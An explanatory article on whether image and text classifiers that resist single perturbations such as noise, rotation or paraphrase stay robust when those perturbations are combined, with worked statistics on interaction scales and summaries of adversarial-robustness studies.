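# Do robustness results for single perturbations hold when perturbations are combined?

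## What a test of one perturbation shows and leaves open

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving the correct output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A photo of a dog in fog still shows a dog, and a question with two spelling mistakes still has the same answer. Most robustness tests make one change at a time, such as adding noise to an image, rotating it or paraphrasing a sentence, and count how often the model goes wrong. In ordinary use, inputs often have several changes at once. A phone photo can be dark, tilted and blurry, and people writing in a second language also mistype. Working out whether good scores on the separate tests carry over to such inputs takes both logic and experiments.

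A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should not change the correct output. An *axis* is one kind of perturbation, and it can take several levels. A *single-axis test* varies one axis and leaves the others at their default. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard example, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to a large collection of labelled photographs. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph, and a classifier gets a score for each type. Testing every pair of types at every pair of severities would take 2,625 versions of each photograph, or twice that if order counts, which helps explain why people test one axis at a time.

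*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) tests models on handwritten digits under two kinds of perturbation. The first is pixel noise, where an attacker may change the value of every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The second is a small rotation combined with a small sideways or vertical shift, also within fixed limits. These limits are the *budget*, the largest perturbation that the test allows. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation the test finds. One model classified 99.47% of the clean digits correctly, and 94.08% under the worst of a grid of 300 rotations and shifts. Under noise, the same model scored 95.20% against one attack program and 91.32% against a stronger one. Because a better search can lower the score in this way, robust accuracy is an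 upper limit on how well the model would do against a perfect attacker. A *certificate*, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output, rules out the possibility that a stronger attack would succeed, but whether two certified budgets can be added is a separate problem.

Tests on text work much the same way. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) gives language models exam questions in the English of people whose first language is, for example, Arabic or French, and adds typing errors at a set rate. First language is a category with no size, while the typo rate serves as a budget that limits how much the text is changed. The score is accuracy at a given typo rate, not accuracy under the most damaging typos possible. Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction for images, between average-case performance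 on common corruptions and worst-case performance within a small budget.

A robustness test assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct output. Software engineers call this style of checking metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains that the tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs, only how the outputs should relate when the inputs are related. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models with 36 kinds of input change, and the models failed 18% of them on average and up to 80% for a single kind. But some apparent failures are errors in the test, because a paraphrase or a misspelling can change the meaning of the input. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 published code changes that were all supposed to preserve a program's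 meaning and found that 23 did not. Combining perturbations makes this problem worse, because changes that each preserve the correct answer can alter it together. For example, rotating an image of a 6 by ten degrees leaves it a 6, but eighteen such rotations turn it into a 9. A tester therefore has to check that a combination preserves the correct answer before counting a failure against the model.

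### Three different inputs

Applying perturbation A to an input x gives A(x), applying perturbation B gives B(x), and applying A and then B gives B(A(x)). If x is an upright 7, A(x) might be a tilted 7, B(x) an upright 7 with faint noise, and B(A(x)) a tilted 7 with faint noise. These three perturbed images are different arrays of numbers, so labeling the first two correctly does not guarantee that a classifier will label the third correctly. A classifier could label A(x) and B(x) correctly for every digit and still mislabel every B(A(x)), and testing A and B separately would never reveal those errors.

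Real classifiers tend to give similar inputs similar labels, so passing the separate tests is some evidence that a model will handle the combination. But the test of B only shows that B does no harm when applied to a clean input x, and in the combination B is applied to A(x). To infer that the combination is also harmless, we have to assume that the model is about as robust around A(x) as around x. The test of A does not establish this, because it shows only that A(x) gets the right label, not how close A(x) is to getting a wrong one.

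The premise is more plausible if the clean test set already contains many tilted sevens, because a noise test on that set has then covered some tilted, noisy ones. It has little support if A moves inputs to a region that the training data rarely covered. Rowe and colleagues treat the premise as a requirement for robustness, so a robust classifier should be no more vulnerable to noise on rotated images than on natural ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) had already warned in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness results for different perturbation types "may not compose". Their example was about combining models, where an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

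### Union and composition

"Robust to both A and B" can mean two things. Under a *union*, each input gets one perturbation, whichever of the listed kinds is worst for the model. Under a *composition*, also called stacking, each input gets two or more perturbations in sequence.

Separate tests of two perturbations put bounds on the failure rate of their union. Suppose A and B each break 10% of items, meaning that the model gets those items wrong after the change. The union breaks every item that A or B breaks, so its failure rate is 10% if they break the same items and 20% if they have none in common. In general, the union's failure rate lies between the larger of the separate rates and their sum, and a tester who kept the item-by-item results can find the exact rate by counting the items that either one breaks. The digit classifier above fails on 8.68% of items under the stronger noise attack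 and on 5.92% under rotation, so its union rate must lie between 8.68% and 14.60%. Rowe and colleagues measured 10.33%.

Composition has no such limits. If A and B each break 10% of items, applying them in sequence may break anything from none to all of them. It may break none if A turns the image ten degrees clockwise and B turns it ten degrees back, because B(A(x)) is then the original image, apart from some blurring. It may break all of them because B(A(x)) can differ from both A(x) and B(x), so items that survive each change alone can still fail under the combination. The digit classifier fails on 78.03% of items when noise is added after rotation, more than five times the ceiling for the union of its failures under each change alone.

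When the changes are fixed, as when a tester translates every question into Korean and then misspells it, the combined harm can be zero. An attacker who chooses the size of each change can set all but one to zero, and so can always use a single perturbation. Rowe and colleagues define their attacker this way, so every input available under their union is also available under their composition. For such an attacker, the composition does at least as much harm as the union, so passing a perfect test of the composition would imply passing the union, but not vice versa.

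A test that stacks perturbations also needs a rule for how much of each budget the attacker can use. Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use the full noise budget and the full rotation budget on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh make the two perturbations share, so if the noise uses 40% of its budget, the rotation gets 60% of its own. Rowe and colleagues object that sharing limits the attacker unreasonably, since people cannot tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with the noise added. That seems right for judging how safe a model is in use. But sharing is useful in an experiment because it holds the total amount of change roughly constant, so any extra harm comes from combining the perturbations.

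The order of perturbations can matter too. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write a stack as nested functions, each with its own interval of permitted strengths. A brightness change adds a constant to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel. The program then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A pixel at 0.5 that gets 0.2 brighter and then has its contrast multiplied by 1.2 ends at 0.84. With the contrast change first, it ends at 0.80. Limiting the values also makes some changes irreversible. For example, a pixel at 0.9 brightened by 0.2 stops at 1.0, so darkening it by 0.2 leaves it at 0.8 instead of 0.9. Six changes have 720 possible orders. *CARBEN* (2022), an interactive demonstration, lets users rearrange the changes and see the image each order produces.

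When text is changed twice, the second change often undoes the first. A translator who meets a misspelled word will usually translate the word the writer meant, so the misspelling usually survives only if it is added after translation. In ordinary software testing, earlier experiments showed that merging several input changes into one test to save effort could detect fewer faults than testing the changes separately. Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (ESEC/FSE 2021) gave conditions under which merging does not reduce the ability to detect faults. The conditions concern whether each change maps different inputs and outputs to different results. Without some such assurance, a combined test can add to the single tests but cannot replace them.

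### A margin model

A simple model can show how two perturbations that are harmless separately do great damage together. In it, each item has a margin, which is how far, in points, the tested model is from getting that item wrong. Each perturbation removes some points, and the item fails once its margin is used up. If perturbations A and B each remove 10 points, together they remove 20.

Suppose first that every margin is 15 points. A and B each leave a margin of 5 when applied alone, so neither breaks anything. Together they break everything, so the combined harm is *superadditive*, meaning larger than the sum of the separate harms.

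If 30% of items have a margin of 5 and the rest have a margin of 50, A alone breaks the weak 30%, and so does B. Both together still break only that 30%, because the strong items have 30 points left. The separate harms sum to 60%, so the combined harm is *subadditive*. The harms add exactly if margins are spread evenly from 0 to 100, because each change then breaks 10% of items and the two together break 20%.

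In this model, harm is superadditive exactly when more items have margins between 10 and 20 than between 0 and 10. A single-axis test at this strength counts the items below 10 but not those between 10 and 20. A model with excellent separate scores has few items below 10, so even a moderate number between 10 and 20 will make the combination look far worse than the parts. A model that is already failing badly may have few items left in that range. Testing a single axis at double strength would help, provided that points lost to A and points lost to B are interchangeable. That assumption could fail, since a rotation might well make noise more damaging, so that B removes 10 points from an upright digit and 25 from a tilted one.

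Still, the model shows that a jump in the failure rate does not prove that one change amplifies the other, because the points add exactly in all three cases. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, make the same point about memory. In their illustration, the effects of study and delay add on a hidden scale of memory strength, but the recall rate an experimenter would observe falls with a longer delay by 16 percentage points after thorough study and by 30 after light study.

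Ecologists have debated the same question for years, about deaths rather than wrong answers. In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) compare rules for predicting deaths when a population faces two stresses at once. In their example, one stress alone kills 30% and the other kills 11%. If only the worse stress counts, the joint figure is 30%. If the two act independently, it is about 38%, and plain addition gives 41%. If each animal has a single capacity for stress that both draw on, as in the margin model, the prediction is 78%. No single rule was clearly best when they re-analysed 121 experiments. Only 54% of the joint effects fell within the range of the rules, and most of the rules predicted too few deaths. They also found that the strength of the individual stresses was the best predictor of the size of the joint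 effect, which is a fair reason to keep running single tests.

Which rule fits depends partly on whether the same items are sensitive to both perturbations. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* that if two stresses hit the same individuals, the worse one decides the outcome, and if they hit entirely different individuals, the harms add. For two perturbations that each break 10% of items, the combined failure rate would be 10% if they break the same items, 20% if they break entirely different items, and 19% if the sensitivities are unrelated. All three figures lie within the limits for a union because the reasoning assumes that an item fails under the combination only if it would have failed under one of the perturbations alone. A combined rate above 20% requires items that pass under each perturbation alone but fail under both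 together, and tests of single perturbations cannot find such items.

Epidemiologists also look for such cases, but they can only infer them, because they can't observe the same person both smoking and not smoking over the same period. A tester can run a model on all four versions of an item (unperturbed, with each perturbation alone, and with both) and count the cases, allowing for some randomness in the model's answers.

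### Interaction, and the scale it depends on

The usual measure compares four failure rates: p₀₀ with neither change, p₁₀ with A alone, p₀₁ with B alone, and p₁₁ with both. The *interaction* is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which simplifies to p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. The effects are superadditive if this value is positive and subadditive if it is negative. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies the measure to smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both, so the interaction is +2.99 percentage points.

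The same combination can look worse or milder than expected, depending on whether the separate effects are expected to add or multiply. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Together they multiplied it by 41, which is more than the sum of the two effects but less than their product, about 53.

The failure rate that additivity predicts for two combined changes depends on the scale. Suppose a model fails on 5% of items at baseline and on 10% under either change alone. In plain probability, each change adds 5 points, so additivity predicts 15% under both. Many statistical analyses instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the failure rate divided by the success rate. The baseline odds are 5/95 and the odds under one change are 10/90, so each change multiplies the odds by 2.11. Multiplying the baseline odds by 2.11 twice gives 19/81, a failure rate of 19%. An observed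 rate of 17% would be above the additive prediction in probability and below it in log-odds.

| Scale | What "no interaction" means | Predicted failure rate | An observed 17% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | percentage points add | 15% | superadditive |
| Log-odds | odds multiply | 19% | subadditive |
| Logarithm of the failure rate | failure rates multiply | 20% | subadditive |

All of these rows are correct. If two perturbations each have an effect and don't interact on one scale, they must interact on another. VanderWeele and Knol show this, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) repeats it for medical experiments. Reporting that two perturbations "interact" therefore gives readers almost no information unless the report also names the scale.

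Some patterns hold on every scale. If A and B each break nothing alone but together break everything, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects on any scale, because both separate effects are zero. If A, B and the two together all break the same 30%, the combined effect is smaller than the sum on any scale. Intermediate results, like the 17%, are larger than the sum on one scale and smaller on another.

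For those, the choice of scale should depend on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol favour plain probability for public health because it counts cases. Clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though asbestos multiplies risk by more among non-smokers. The same argument applies to anyone who wants to know how many extra failures a combination will cause. However, adding probabilities can give impossible predictions, such as 105% of items breaking when two changes separately break 55% and 50%, whereas log-odds cannot. Testers should not compute on one scale and discuss the results on another, which is apparently common. Pimentel and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the marine studies in one review analysed logarithms, which tests whether effects multiply, but discussed the results as if they had tested whether effects add.

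Chance can also produce a small interaction. Walter and Belo note that medical trials of two treatments at once are often too small to detect an interaction between them. With 1,000 separate items in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction in the example is about 1.9 percentage points, so an excess of 2 points over the predicted 15% could easily be noise. Publishing all four failure rates, with the number of items in each condition, lets readers check the effects of both scale and chance.

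## Images with both pixel noise and rotation

Two studies, one by Tramèr and Boneh and the other by Rowe and colleagues, each measured the union and the composition on the same image networks. Both used pixel noise and a rotation combined with a small shift (called "rotation" below, unless the text separates them). In each study, some networks were more than 20 points less accurate when the attacker could apply both perturbations to one image than when the attacker had to choose one. Both groups also proved theorems about a simplified classification task, which help explain when stacking perturbations should matter.

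The noise tests described so far use an ℓ∞ limit, which lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. An ℓ1 limit instead caps the total size of the changes across all pixels, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. Below, "noise" means ℓ∞ noise unless otherwise stated.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh analyse, a coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1, and the input is a list of numbers, called features, that stand in for pixels. One strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each of d weak features has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. With 200 weak features and α = 2, the strong feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, and η is about 0.14. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 56% of the time, but the strong feature and the sum of all 200 weak features each have the right sign 98% of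 the time. On clean inputs, a classifier can therefore do equally well using either the strong feature or the weak ones.

If the attacker's noise can change every feature by 2η (0.28 here), the mean of each weak feature moves from +0.14 to −0.14 when the label is +1, and the sum of the weak features points to the wrong label 98% of the time. The mean of the strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.72, and its sign is still right about 92% of the time. A classifier that has to resist noise should therefore use the strong feature.

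Rotation has the opposite effect. The features lie on a grid, and a small rotation or shift swaps the strong feature with the feature at one of N positions (for example, N is 49 if shifts can go up to three pixels each way). The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so moving them around doesn't change their distribution. A classifier can resist rotation by ignoring those N positions and adding up the other features, which gives the right label at least 95% of the time. But this classifier doesn't use the strong feature, so it isn't robust to noise.

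No single classifier can avoid this conflict. The proof compares a noisy input whose label is +1 with a rotated input whose label is −1. The weak features point to −1 in both inputs, while the strong feature in the noisy input points to +1. In the rotated input, the attacker can move the strong feature to one of the 49 positions and replace it with a weak feature that happens to look like a strong +1. The two inputs are then almost indistinguishable but need different labels. The error rate, averaged over the two perturbations, is therefore at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the numerical example, it is at least about 42.5% for any single classifier, even though two separate classifiers could each keep their error below 10%.

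Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbations *mutually exclusive* when robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. Noise and rotation are nearly exclusive in this task. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise are fully exclusive at suitable budgets, because ℓ1 noise can concentrate on the strong feature and reverse it.

Robustness to both noise and rotation is easier to achieve on real images than in Tramèr and Boneh's task, which they warn is much simpler than real data. They tested networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. To train on the union, where the attacker can choose either noise or rotation, they made a noisy and a rotated version of every training image, each chosen to fool the network, and trained on whichever fooled it more. On CIFAR-10, this network scored 65.7% under the union. A network trained on noise alone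 scored 71.0% under noise, which is roughly the best score to expect under the union, but only 8.7% when the attacker could also choose rotation. On MNIST, the union-trained network scored 83.8%, compared with a best expected score of 91.4%. Training on the union therefore works, but the scores are five to eight points below the best expected.

The digit network scored 89.6% under noise and 85.6% under rotation. Its union score was 83.8%, only slightly below its rotation score, so most digits that failed under noise must also have failed under rotation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easy to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. If that fully explained the overlap, stacking the two perturbations should do little extra harm, because the easy images would survive it.

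### Splitting one budget between two changes

To find out, they used the shared-budget attack described earlier (the "mixture"). For each image, the attacker picks a share β and may use up to β of the rotation budget and 1 − β of the noise budget. On CIFAR-10, the full rotation budget was 30 degrees plus a shift of three pixels, and the full noise budget was 4/255 of the brightness range. A share of 0 or 1 allows only one kind of perturbation, so the mixture includes everything in the union.

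Mixing two types of noise is no more effective against a linear classifier than using the stronger type alone. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and assigns a label based on the sign of the total. Halving a noise pattern therefore halves its effect on the total. Suppose the worst ℓ∞ noise can lower the total by 10 and the worst ℓ1 noise can lower it by 8. A mixture can lower it by at most a weighted average of 10 and 8, which never exceeds 10, so ℓ∞ noise alone could cause any misclassification that the mixture causes. This is the paper's Claim 3, which also covers classifiers that are linear only within the noise budgets around each image.

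Classifiers whose decision boundaries curve within those budgets have no such protection. Tramèr and Boneh give an example in which a non-linear classifier gets at least 65% of inputs right under the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, while no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy under the mixture. The attacker uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of the weak features to zero, and one third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to zero. The input then no longer depends on the label, so the failure does not seem to be the classifier's fault.

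Mixing rotation with noise helps the attacker even against a linear classifier, because a small part of the rotation budget can do as much damage as all of it. Theorem 4 proves this, assuming that every weight is positive and that the strong feature has the largest weight. The proof constructs an input on which the most harmful move takes the strong feature to one particular position, which requires only a small rotation. Suppose the total starts at 1.1, and that this move and the full noise budget each lower it by 1. Either perturbation alone leaves 0.1, so the label doesn't change. With 49 positions, the move uses 2/49 of the rotation budget, which leaves 96% of the noise budget. Together they lower the total by 1.96, and the label flips.

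This is the same as the margin model, except that the attacker gets nearly two full budgets instead of one. The theorem shows only that such inputs exist, not how common they are among real images. To find out, Tramèr and Boneh attacked their union-trained networks. They tried random rotations of each image, ran a noise attack on each rotated image with the remaining budget, and kept the worst result. For two kinds of noise, they used an attack that alternates between updating one and the other.

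| Images and perturbations | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh read these results as matching the theory, which seems broadly right. The loss for two kinds of noise is only 31 of the 1,000 images tested. The network may not be quite linear around those images, or the alternating attack may simply search better than two separate attacks. The losses with rotation, 97 photographs and 212 digits, are much harder to explain by a better search. They also rule out the idea that images are either robust to everything or to nothing. More than a fifth of the digits survived noise and rotation separately but failed under a mixture of the two, although the attacker's total budget was no larger.

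### Full budgets on both changes

Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use the full noise budget and the full rotation budget on the same image. Under this composition, the attacker can produce every noisy version of every rotated image. That set is much larger than the union, which contains only the noisy versions of the upright image and the rotated versions without noise.

They prove that no linear classifier can do better than chance against this attacker on nearly the same artificial task, if the noise budget is again 2η and rotation can move the strong feature to an eighth of all positions. The argument works out what the best linear classifier would have to look like:

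- It should ignore every feature that the strong feature cannot reach, because noise reverses those features and they only mislead.
- It must give some weight to every reachable position, or the attacker would move the strong feature to a position that the classifier ignores.
- It should weight the reachable positions equally, because the attacker would otherwise choose the one with the least weight.

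The strong feature now has the same weight as each weak feature, and the noise has shifted the weak features towards the wrong label on average. With 1,600 features, η = 0.075 and 200 reachable positions, a perfectly reliable strong feature contributes 0.85 towards the right label after the noise. The 199 weak features together contribute about 14.9 towards the wrong label, with a standard deviation of 14.1. The total has the right sign only about 16% of the time. On clean inputs, adding up all 1,600 features gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

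The new theorem shows that linear classifiers fail against the composition in this task. It does not show that the composition is worse than the union, because Tramèr and Boneh had already shown, at the same noise budget and with only a slightly different strong feature, that no classifier of any kind does much better than chance against the union once N is large. The evidence that the composition is worse comes from Theorem 4 and from experiments.

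Rowe and colleagues used TRADES, a training method that penalises a network for errors on clean images and, with a weight β (unrelated to the share β above), for changing its output when the image is perturbed. They trained networks on different threats and attacked all of them in the same ways. To train the all-three network in the table below, they perturbed each image with noise, rotation or both, chosen at random. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with β = 6 under the stronger of their two noise attacks.

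| Network trained on | Clean | Noise | Rotation | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| Union | 84.72% | 50.66% | 77.39% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Composition | 82.77% | 39.84% | 68.01% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| All three | 83.65% | 49.45% | 76.01% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

The network trained on the union scores 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the one trained on all three threats on clean images, noise, rotation and the union. On the composition, it scores 21 points lower, failing on 86% of images compared with 65%. Someone choosing between the two networks by their separate scores, or even by the union score, would therefore pick the one that does worse on the composition.

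The interaction is also much larger in the union-trained network. If failure rates added, 57% of images would fail under the composition, but 86% do, an excess of 29 points. For the network trained on all three, the excess is 6 points. The choice of scale doesn't explain the difference, since the excesses are about 25 and 2 points if log-odds add instead.

A likely reason is that the union-trained network was never trained to resist noise on rotated images. It learned to resist noise on upright images and to recognise rotated images without noise, whereas about a third of the all-three network's training images had both perturbations. Rowe and colleagues also compared outputs on 128 photographs. With noise added, the all-three network's output stayed about as close to its output on the original photograph under large rotations as under small ones. Training on all three also took less time,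 about 30 hours compared with about 50 for the union.

Coverage cannot be the full explanation, because the network trained only on compositions did worse on them than the network trained on all three. Perhaps learning only from the hardest images makes it hard to learn anything well, and the composition-only network did score poorly on noise alone. Rowe and colleagues conclude that alternating between threats may be necessary, but their results on digits are less clear. On compositions of digits, the composition-only network did better than the network trained on all three at β = 1 (55.61% vs. 49.47%) but worse at β = 6 (58.21% vs. 61.74%). They used the same random seed for every experiment, so the table doesn't show how much these rankings would vary between training runs.

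The digit results also show that a small change in union accuracy can accompany a large change in composition accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 6 in the union-trained network increased its union accuracy from 89.67% to 91.25% and its composition accuracy from 21.97% to 44.52%.

### Rotation and shift as two changes

A rotation with a shift is already a combined perturbation, and it is a cleaner test than noise because a program can try every combination on a grid. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) did this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using limits of 30 degrees and three pixels that the later studies adopted. An ordinary digit network had an accuracy of 89.80% under the worst shift, 70.98% under the worst rotation and 26.02% under the worst combination. The separate failure rates add up to 39%, but the network failed on 74% of digits under the combination. It therefore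 classified at least a third of the digits correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone on the grid, but misclassified them under some combination of the two.

Training on combinations almost removed the effect. Engstrom and colleagues trained another digit network on the hardest of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image. It scored 99.01% under shifts, 98.62% under rotations and 97.32% under both. Its combined failure rate of 2.7% is only slightly above the sum of the separate rates, 2.4%, so separate tests would have predicted the combined result fairly well for a network trained this way.

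The combined harm isn't always greater than the sum of the separate harms. On ImageNet photographs, an ordinary network scored 75.96% on clean images, 60.42% under shifts and 44.98% under rotations. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 29% under both, close to the actual 31.42%. When Engstrom and colleagues added noise to rotations and shifts, accuracy also fell roughly additively. None of their networks had trained on both noise and rotation, so each was probably weak against at least one of them, which leaves few images that could survive each attack separately and fail only under both. The large gaps in Rowe and colleagues' table appear in networks that had become good at both separate tests.

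### Whether the tests were fair and strong enough

Part of the loss under two full budgets could come from the larger amount of change rather than from the combination. The split-budget results show that combining noise and rotation does harm by itself, but not how much of the full-budget loss it causes. Tramèr and Boneh's union-trained CIFAR-10 network lost 9.7 points between the union and the mixture, and Rowe and colleagues' lost 35.6 points between the union and the composition. These losses are hard to compare because Rowe and colleagues' network faced about twice as much noise, and the training methods and attacks also differed. A split-budget attack on the same networks would separate the two causes.

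Full budgets still seem fair for this pair of perturbations, because people cannot see the noise. They may be unfair for two visible changes. For example, heavy blur and thick fog might each leave a dog recognisable but together hide it completely, and a network's failure on that image would be weak evidence that it lacks robustness. The 21-point gap between the two networks does not depend on the budgets being fair, because both faced the same attack.

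Rotation also pushes parts of the picture out of the frame, and this missing content could excuse some failures. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing each CIFAR-10 photograph on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off. An ordinary network trained on such images still classified only 6.55% of them correctly under the worst combination of rotation and shift, compared with 2.80% without the canvas.

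The attacks had weaknesses, most of which make the composition scores too high. Rowe and colleagues tried 12 angles, spaced more than five degrees apart. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 and found that the angles that fool a network are often scattered, with safe angles in between, so a coarse grid can miss them. More importantly, Rowe and colleagues added noise only to the rotated image that was hardest for the network before the noise, but a different rotation could easily make the image more vulnerable to noise. A full search would run the noise attack on all 300 combinations of angle and shift, which would take 300 times as much computation.

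Better searches would therefore probably lower all the composition scores, including the 35.33% of the network trained on all three threats, but might not lower them equally. It is reassuring that a stronger noise attack lowered the scores of both that network and the union-trained one by five or six points, yet the gap between them only changed from 20 points to 21.

A weak attack on the separate perturbations causes the opposite error. It makes the union score too high, which exaggerates the extra harm from stacking. Tramèr and Boneh encountered this problem with digits. Most noise attacks use the gradient to find which small pixel changes would increase the network's error fastest. One network scored 78.1% under a gradient attack with ℓ2 noise, where the square root of the summed squared pixel changes is limited, but 14.0% under an attack that ignores gradients. Training had hidden the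 useful gradients instead of making the network resistant to the noise. Tramèr and Boneh therefore left out the mixture of noise types on digits. A weak attack can also overstate robustness to rotation. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Engstrom and colleagues measured 62.69% accuracy with a gradient search over rotations and shifts, 20.13% with ten random tries, and 2.80% with the full grid.

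### Several perturbation types in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on defending against several perturbations aims for robustness to their union. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved training against three kinds of noise. At each step of the attack, their method tries a small change of every kind and keeps the one that increases the network's loss most, so the attack can switch between kinds. This raised accuracy under the union on CIFAR-10 from 40.6% to 47.0%.

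Progress on harder image collections has been slow. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) build a network of several experts, each suited to a different kind of noise, with a router that picks an expert for every image. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network raised accuracy under the union of the same three kinds of noise by 2.37 points over the best earlier method in their comparison. The comparison included the method of Maini and colleagues. Accuracy could not be higher against a perfect attacker who could also apply several kinds of noise at once. Testing on one kind of noise still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten models from a public robustness leaderboard lost 23.5 points on average when the test went from ℓ∞ noise alone to the worst of several kinds.

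It remains especially hard to make a model robust to both noise and visible changes. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) describes one earlier method that keeps 25.5% accuracy under noise on CIFAR-100 but only 2.9% under colour changes, and another that keeps 30.3% under colour changes but 4.7% under noise. Its own method scores 13.6% and 37.4%. This method uses the frequencies in an image to predict the kind of attack, then sends the image to an expert for that kind.

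Sorting images by attack type could work poorly when attacks are combined. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple version of this strategy. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a program could send images with black corners to a rotation-trained network and all others to a noise-trained one. On separate tests of noise and rotation, its average score would match that of using each network on the attack it was trained for. But a rotated image with noise would go to the rotation-trained network, which scored 0.0% under noise. The newer systems are more sophisticated, and training their experts on images with both perturbations might solve the problem, but testing each perturbation separately would not reveal whether it had.

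Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, work with 21 types of attack, including fog, blur and three kinds of noise. They took a noise-robust network, trained it briefly on one type at a time, and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on noise helped against most of the visible changes, but training on most visible changes weakened the network against noise. Over all pairs, the losses were larger than the gains. They cite mutually exclusive perturbations as a fundamental limit. That claim is too strong if it rests on the theorem, which is about an artificial task. Their measurements are better evidence of a conflict in real networks. They note that real images can undergo noise, compression and bad weather at the same time, but their method trains on one attack per step.

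*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) observes that work on defending against multiple attacks has assumed the defender knows all of them in advance. A combination of two known perturbations is in effect another attack, which may not be among those the defender knows.

Papers have also become less consistent in how they use the word "union". *S2O* (2026) explains that accuracy under a union cannot exceed the lowest of the separate scores, but *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the scores under two kinds of noise. By that measure, the union-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above would get 64% instead of 49.86%, and its composition score of 14.25% would look even more surprising.

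Some recent studies combine perturbations, mostly to test systems rather than train them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) defines a score for pairs of perturbations in robot-control models. The score is positive when a model can handle both together. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests software that estimates position and orientation from images, and searches over rotation and contrast jointly. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and large contrast changes, almost no cases survived the search.

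## Images changed in colour, contrast, angle and noise in sequence

Hsiung and colleagues combined up to six perturbations on one image, changing its hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast and adding ℓ∞ noise. They also tested each perturbation alone, so their results show how well the separate scores predict the combined ones.

Each change has its own allowed range. Hue can shift by any amount, so a red car can turn green or blue. The attacker can multiply saturation (colour strength) and contrast by anything from 0.7 to 1.3, raise or lower brightness by up to a fifth of the full range, and rotate the image by up to 10 degrees either way. The noise limit is 4/255 of the brightness range on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacker can use the full range of every change on the same image, as in Rowe and colleagues' tests.

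### Searching for the worst strengths and order

The attack program sets the strength of one change at a time. For rotation, it starts at a random angle within the limits and uses the gradient to find whether a larger or smaller angle would increase the network's error. It adjusts the angle slightly in that direction and repeats this up to ten times. It then applies the next change to the rotated image and searches for that change's strength in the same way, stopping as soon as the network mislabels the image.

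The gradient search takes much less computation than trying every combination. With ten levels for each of five changes, a grid has 100,000 combinations for a single order of the changes, while the search takes 250 steps even with five fresh starts for each change. Hsiung and colleagues found that their search also fooled networks more often than a grid did.

To find a damaging order, the program keeps a table of weights, one for each change at each position in the sequence. It builds a blended image by applying a weighted mixture of all the changes at every position, and raises the weights that increase the network's error. It then converts the weights into an actual order and uses that order to attack the network. It runs up to five rounds of this, which is far less work than trying all 720 orders.

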